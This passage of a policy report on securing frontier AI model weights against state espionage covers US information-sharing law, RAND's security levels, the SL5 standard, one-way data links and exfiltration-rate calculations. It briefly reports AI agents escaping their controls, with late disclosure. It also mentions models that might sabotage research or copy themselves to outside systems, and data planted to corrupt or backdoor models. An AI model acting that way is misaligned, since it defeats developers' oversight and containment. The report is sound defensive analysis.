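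CISA's channel is the easiest to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* describes guidance for AI developers on reporting incidents, suspicious behavior and vulnerabilities to the agency and its partners. CISA based the guidance on two exercises in 2024 with more than 150 participants, the second at Scale AI. Taking part is voluntary, and companies can mark how widely recipients may share what they report.

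In July 2026 CISA also created ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils for cooperation with the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The councils will run for an initial two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). AI is not a separate sector on the traditional list of critical infrastructure sectors, though an AI developer might fit under information technology.

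The FBI notifies victims whether or not they do business with the government. A developer can prepare by giving its local FBI office a contact who answers at night and has the authority to disconnect machines. It can also report its own incidents, which OpenAI chose not to do after a hacker broke into its internal forum in 2023. If it had, the FBI might have been able to compare the hacker's traces with other cases.

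### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Much of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has repeatedly renewed for short periods. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a company that shares threat information under the Act is exempt from some liability, including under antitrust law. The information also keeps its trade secret protection and is exempt from disclosure under public records laws. Trade secret protection is particularly important to an AI developer because a report on a break-in may reveal how its training systems work.

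The Act also protects companies that monitor their own networks for security. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that such monitoring might otherwise violate wiretapping or surveillance rules.

The original Act ran until September 30, 2025. It has since lapsed twice:

- It expired at the start of the government shutdown on October 1, 2025. Congress restored it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026.
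- It expired again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension through September 30 on February 3.
- In September Congress extended it once more, through December 11, 2026.

As of mid-November 2026, the House had passed a defense bill whose Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to stay able to share indicators in real time, as far as the protection of classified information allows. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations had asked congressional leaders to keep the section. The Senate had not begun debate on its own version, and a vote to begin failed 50–46 in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's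 *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

Another lapse might do less immediate harm than the business associations fear. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the 2025 shutdown lapse had a limited effect on sharing, possibly because companies expected Congress to restore the protections soon. If Congress stopped restoring them, companies could become more cautious, and a developer's lawyers might want to review each report before it goes out. Even a two-day delay would matter if an intruder were copying weights at the time.

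### The proposed AI center and Gold Eagle

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in other industries, including banking and electricity, have long used such centers to tell one another about attacks. By mid-November 2026, it seems no one had publicly announced that the AI center had opened.

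The plan described the center as a way to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it might concentrate on banks and power companies that use AI rather than on protecting AI developers from spies. However, another part of the plan asked defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats.

Gold Eagle, a newer project, sounds similar but has a narrower purpose. The government announced it in July 2026 to coordinate work on software flaws that AI systems find. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, and AI developers can take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Participants confirm that reported flaws are real, avoid duplicating one another's work and get fixes out faster. The White House would not say which companies had joined, according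 to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

Gold Eagle could reduce a foreign service's supply of zero-days, but it isn't designed to alert a developer to someone already in its network. It may also depend on the 2015 Act. Industry groups wrote to Congress that the administration considers the Act's protections essential to the project.

On November 12, the president's AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reports. Such standards might eventually do some of what the proposed center was meant to do, but they would mainly bring information to the government, and developers would still need a way to get warnings back.

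### When the government knows and the company doesn't

The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that mitigating a Tier V or VI threat is "impossible without filling these intelligence gaps". The gaps were in what the United States knew about the organizations that build an adversary's cyber weapons, and about their tools, leaders and intentions. The board also judged American intelligence on such threats to military systems inadequate.

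This claim is most convincing for altered hardware. The Americans found the typewriter implants in Moscow only after a tip from an allied service, and an AI developer can't take apart every chip it buys. The claim is less convincing for theft over a network, where the intruder has to do things that hunters can see. The board also said that specific intelligence provides only "some mitigation" against planted vulnerabilities.

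The board was advising the Pentagon, which can read what the intelligence agencies collect. A private developer has a further problem, because the government will not share everything it knows.

Suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to a server that a foreign service is preparing for an attack on an AI company. If the NSA gives the company the server's address, the company will block it. The foreign service may then notice that only this company is blocking a server it has never used. It would suspect a leak, abandon the server and perhaps find out how the NSA got in. The NSA would lose a source that might have revealed ten later attacks.

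An agency can reduce this risk by waiting until the server has been active elsewhere, by adding the address to a long list of others, or by leaving out how it learned of the address. But waiting delays the warning, and hunters who receive only an address don't know which of their systems to examine, or whether the address was dangerous last week or two years ago.

Security clearances solve only part of this problem. The 2015 Act required agencies to set up procedures for sharing classified indicators with people who have the right clearance. A developer can employ such people, especially if it already does classified work, but an employee who reads a classified warning may not be allowed to tell uncleared colleagues what to search for. A developer that wants to use these warnings needs at least a few cleared people on its threat-hunting team.

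The value of the target affects the government's decision too. An agency might let a subcontractor lose some drawings to protect a good source, but it would have a much stronger reason to warn the developer of a leading model. It can give that warning only if it knows which companies have such models and whom to call.

### What AI and cloud companies can see for themselves

Large technology companies have some reason to think they know more than the government about many attacks. Microsoft says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. American law also limits the NSA's monitoring inside the United States. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told senators in 2021 that foreign hackers take advantage of this by working from American servers. The companies that own those servers may be able to see activity on them that the NSA can't.

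The record supports this view fairly well. FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation, which federal agencies had missed in their own networks. Google found the group that had spent more than a year in North American research institutions. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its product, which gave it a source of information that hardly any government has.

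But each company mostly sees its own customers and products. A foreign intelligence service that runs a freely available model on its own machines won't appear in Anthropic's records. Developers can also miss events in their own systems. CNA reported that OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls. The disclosures often came weeks or months after the incidents, and some came only after independent researchers had discovered them. A human intruder who is trying to hide should be harder to notice.

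A 2023 break-in at Microsoft shows how a customer can help detect an attack. Chinese hackers had obtained a signing key that let them forge logins to Microsoft's email service, and they used it to read mail at 22 organizations. The State Department, one of Microsoft's customers, noticed the intrusion when Microsoft had not, because its analysts had earlier written a rule that raised an alert when a program accessed mailboxes in an unusual way. The analysts had no indicator for this attack and, as far as the public account shows, no secret tip.

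The rule worked because the State Department paid for a more expensive license that included the necessary logs. Some other victims didn't have those logs and couldn't have run the same search. Microsoft later gave more customers access to the logs at no extra charge. An AI developer should check which logs its cloud provider will supply, and how long the provider keeps them, before putting any weights on rented servers.

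## What a defense designed for the most capable states adds

Good logs help a developer find an intruder, but an operation in OC5, RAND's class for a top state's highest priorities, might copy the weights before anyone reads the logs. Two designs published in 2026 aim for the matching level of protection, Security Level 5 (SL5), and try to keep the weights from leaving even if nobody notices the intruder. They share much with SP 800-172 but add special buildings, hard limits on outgoing data and much stricter working conditions.

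### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's levels includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Typical protection of the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted, mostly in a standard cloud provider's data centers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Lone professionals | Only on servers, never on laptops; staff log in with physical security keys | Not specified |
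| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine state operations | Separate machines with a hardware limit on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, or a sealed device that runs the model but cannot output its weights | 8 |

The definitions are worded more cautiously at higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas an SL5 system could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so.

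A layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. The number of layers rises because a state may have enough zero-days to get through several.

From SL4 on, RAND also recommends not relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An intruder who takes over a server can switch off a software limit on downloads, but a low-bandwidth cable limits the transfer rate no matter who controls the machines it connects.

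NIST considers decoys essential against an APT. RAND's list includes them from SL3 up, but RAND adds that many experts believe they are ineffective.

### The SL5 standard

Six members of the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, wrote the first draft of a standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They drew on a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI developers. They thank security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

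The standard is written for a developer close to automating AI research. Such a company would get much of a model's value from using it internally, so it could keep the model off the internet without losing its main benefit.

The company would build a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that train, run or examine the protected models. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only signed and tested code. Researchers can't write code interactively in an enclave. When a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs on confined machines elsewhere in the isolated network.

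Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted drives. The accelerators must encrypt data between chips, prevent the rest of the server from reading their memory, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell does not meet these requirements, because it depends on the server's main processor for some of this protection and Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks.

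The rooms follow the applicable parts of ICD 705, the government's rules for intelligence facilities, with interlocking doors and shielding against emissions. Windows and wireless devices are generally forbidden. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later revisions are supposed to map the remaining measures to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. They will probably also address AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the company's own security chief can credibly approve its secure rooms, a job that ICD 705 gives to a government official.

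### Secure inference data centers

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, proposes a facility that would only run finished models, which is known as inference, and would not train new ones.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A simple diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a light sensor at the other, so no command can make the sensor transmit. A customer's question could enter through one diode and the answer could leave through another. An intruder who got in through the first diode could not send data back through it, but the outgoing link would still need its own protection.

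Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, covers the rules for passing data between components. Such proofs are more practical here than for ordinary commercial software because RAND's design uses minimal, single-purpose components. A proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits, such as a signal that leaks through the power supply.

RAND concludes that these centers can be built today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Much of the difference is that the new design is for a narrower job, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim will remain untested until someone builds one, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

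### What the designs take from SP 800-172

The SL5 standard is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, the catalogue from which NIST also took the enhanced requirements in SP 800-172. The standard therefore overlaps with SP 800-172 and often fills in specifics that SP 800-172 leaves blank.

- **Two-person approval:** at least one specially vetted custodian has to take part in any operation on the weights. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret between two people.
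- **Diversity of components:** each link between sites has two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other. This is the layered arrangement that helps confidentiality.
- **Inspection and authenticity:** staff examine critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.
- **Integrity checks:** accelerators verify the signature of every program they run, as well as their firmware.

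In other areas the new designs replace the approach of SP 800-172.

| Principle | SP 800-172 | SL5 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Physical or logical, as the agency or organization chooses | No outside network; separate hardware around the weights |
| Outgoing data | Staff and software watch for suspicious transfers | Hardware caps the rate, or lets data pass one way only |
| Trusted software | Signature checks on software the organization lists | Only approved code near the weights; proofs for a small core |
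| People | Limits on access, with no maximum number | Five levels of vetting; a few custodians |
| Buildings | Alarms, cameras and control of listed components | Shielded rooms built for the purpose |

Segmentation by configuration depends on a firewall's settings, which an administrator can change by mistake or an intruder on purpose. The guest Wi-Fi in Washington, for example, still reached an internal network. To cross a physical gap, someone has to install a cable or carry in a device.

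The standard also fills two of the draft's gaps by adding a tamper protection program and shielded racks for the machines that process protected models.

RAND sets more specific limits on the number of people with access than either NIST or the SL5 standard. Even at SL3, it would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an output-limited system, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access shrank to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

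### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are so much larger than most of what a model produces. If the file has *S* bytes, the thief needs a fraction *f* of them, the link carries *R* bits per second and the thief can use a share *s* of it, the theft takes

8*Sf* / (*Rs*) seconds.

The table assumes that the thief can use the link's full capacity. Its last row uses RAND's example for SL4, in which an installation may send out no more than 5 percent of the size of its weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that averages about 12.7 kilobits per second.

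| Speed | Whole terabyte | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

A thief may not need the whole file. Models often work decently with four bits per weight, which halves a file that uses eight. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might still be useful. A quarter of the weights at four bits each is 125 gigabytes, which would take 12 days to copy out at one megabit per second. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, and preferably less.

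Legitimate traffic can slow the thief down. If real answers fill 90 percent of the link and the thief doesn't want to delay them, the nine days in the table become 93 again. But a thief who controls the machine that sends the answers could hide data inside them, so the developer can't count on this delay.

Legitimate traffic is also the main obstacle to setting a low limit. Language models write in word fragments called tokens, which take up about four bytes each as plain text. RAND's example limit therefore allows about 400 tokens per second, enough for eight people receiving 50 each. A service that answered a million people at that speed would send out 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 83 minutes.

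Splitting the service among many installations helps only partly. A hundred installations can send a hundred times as many answers, but an intruder in all of them could take a different part of the weights from each. The limit therefore suits an unreleased model used by a few hundred researchers far better than a popular product. This may be one reason RAND's experts argued so heatedly about it. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

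Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less data, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before sending them. They set no figure for the limit, which they say should depend on the model's size and the threat. If the outputs are not much smaller than the weights, they advise using other controls.

Low limits also mean that the isolation doesn't have to be perfect. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that leaking a model with 70 billion weights at five kilobits per second would take more than three years. It argues that tolerating such small leaks makes the defenses much cheaper.

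A slow link doesn't protect small secrets, however. At 12.7 kilobits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes a fiftieth of a second to send, and a ten-kilobyte description of a training method takes about six seconds. The speed limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket, so a developer that uses a slow link still needs guarded rooms and two-person rules.

### Why training is harder to isolate

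Running a finished model needs a fixed program, fixed weights, and text going in and out, so the developer can test the program once and then forbid changes. During training, however, researchers keep changing the code and need to look inside the model when something goes wrong. Popular debugging tools give them full access to the weights. From SL3 on, RAND forbids that access unless the researchers work on an isolated network.

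Training also brings in huge amounts of outside data, some of which may have been planted to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues require the company to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. They acknowledge that no screening method yet works against a sophisticated attacker.

The hardest problem is training at several sites. Each site has to send the others its updates to the model, and without compression an update can be as large as the model. At RAND's SL4 limit, sending one terabyte-sized update would take 20 years. The SL5 standard doesn't allow direct network links between enclaves, so large updates would have to travel on encrypted drives. The standard mentions, as a speculative example, distributed training in which the sites exchange drives once a day.

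They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be secure enough instead. If the links could not be, a developer would have to train its most sensitive models at one very large site or find training methods that rarely need to exchange updates.

### Costs, lead times and lost productivity

Nevo roughly estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost a joint public and private program tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 standard gives no cost estimate. Small pilot projects that only run models would come first. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

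Finding enough time may be as hard as finding the money. Chip designers have to include security features before they finalize a design, so a customer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation. Constructing buildings and setting up vetting programs also take years. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer could then work normally until it needed SL5, but would have to pay for much of the preparation in advance.

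The lost productivity is harder to estimate. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights might have to wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object, and popular machine learning platforms probably wouldn't pass the required security review. At SL5, staff would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

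For a company that releases a model every few months, such delays could cost more than the building. The SL5 standard expects AI systems to do most of the research inside the isolated network, which would lighten the burden.

### Whether SP 800-172 is a step toward SL5

A developer that adopts SP 800-172 does work it would need to do at SL5 anyway. It has to know which machines it owns, control its accounts, keep logs and staff a security team. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that such foundations matter, and RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next.

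Critics can reply that the catalogue may take up time and attention that SL5 needs. A security team might spend two years on compliance while the company signs leases for ordinary data centers and orders chips without the features SL5 requires. The company would then have to replace the system the team had documented.

A CMMC Level 3 certificate could also mislead people, because it covers the systems that handle a contractor's CUI, and a developer could keep its weights on other machines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank FAI, describes data centers that train leading models as a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them. On that view, requirements written to protect contractors' documents are a poor measure of those data centers' security.

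RAND's advice answers the first complaint fairly well. A company that has to reach several levels within a few years should start the slow parts of the higher levels immediately, while it works on the lower ones. The complaint about certificates is harder to answer, but a developer should at least say whether its certificate covers the machines that hold its model weights.

NIST's newer work may make the choice less stark. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects the draft to the White House's call for high-security data center standards. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop on the subject lists talks on the SL5 overlay and RAND's SL3. NIST's planned overlay for predictive AI, however, starts from only the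 controls for moderately sensitive federal systems, according to an outline by NIST (2026).

Stopping at SP 800-172 may also be reasonable. If stealing a model saves a thief a few hundred million dollars, spending tens of billions to protect it makes no commercial sense. Stopping there is probably right for a developer whose models are well behind the leaders', since no state is likely to make stealing them a top priority.

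The argument is weaker for the few leading AI companies, because the harm from a theft could go far beyond their own losses. They also have options between SP 800-172 and SL5. A hardware limit on outgoing data suits unreleased models and needs no new building, and a company can reduce the number of people with access at any time. Both measures would probably protect better against a state than the last few dozen requirements in the catalogue.

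### The case for government help

Nevo argues that the market won't produce this much security because companies bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model to use during a war, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't fall. A company that invests heavily on its own may also fall behind rivals that don't. The government would own the facilities he proposes, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

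Some defenses are available only to government bodies and their contractors, including the strongest NSA-certified encryption devices and a program for making chips at trusted factories. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the top states, and suggest information sharing or new legal powers. Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent for special screening rules in a private industry.

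Some measures would help developers and cost far less than a new facility. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the use of Chinese components. A developer could use such a map to decide which parts to inspect, even if it never built an SL5 site.

Government ownership has its own risks. It would give officials a say in who may use the most capable models, and slow procurement could leave the site with outdated chips. The government has also lost valuable secrets. RAND's examples include the theft of federal personnel records and an NSA hacking tool that Chinese hackers acquired years before the flaw it exploited became public. A developer asked to move its weights into an isolated government facility could reasonably demand that outside teams try to steal them first,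 though those losses don't show that such a facility would fail.
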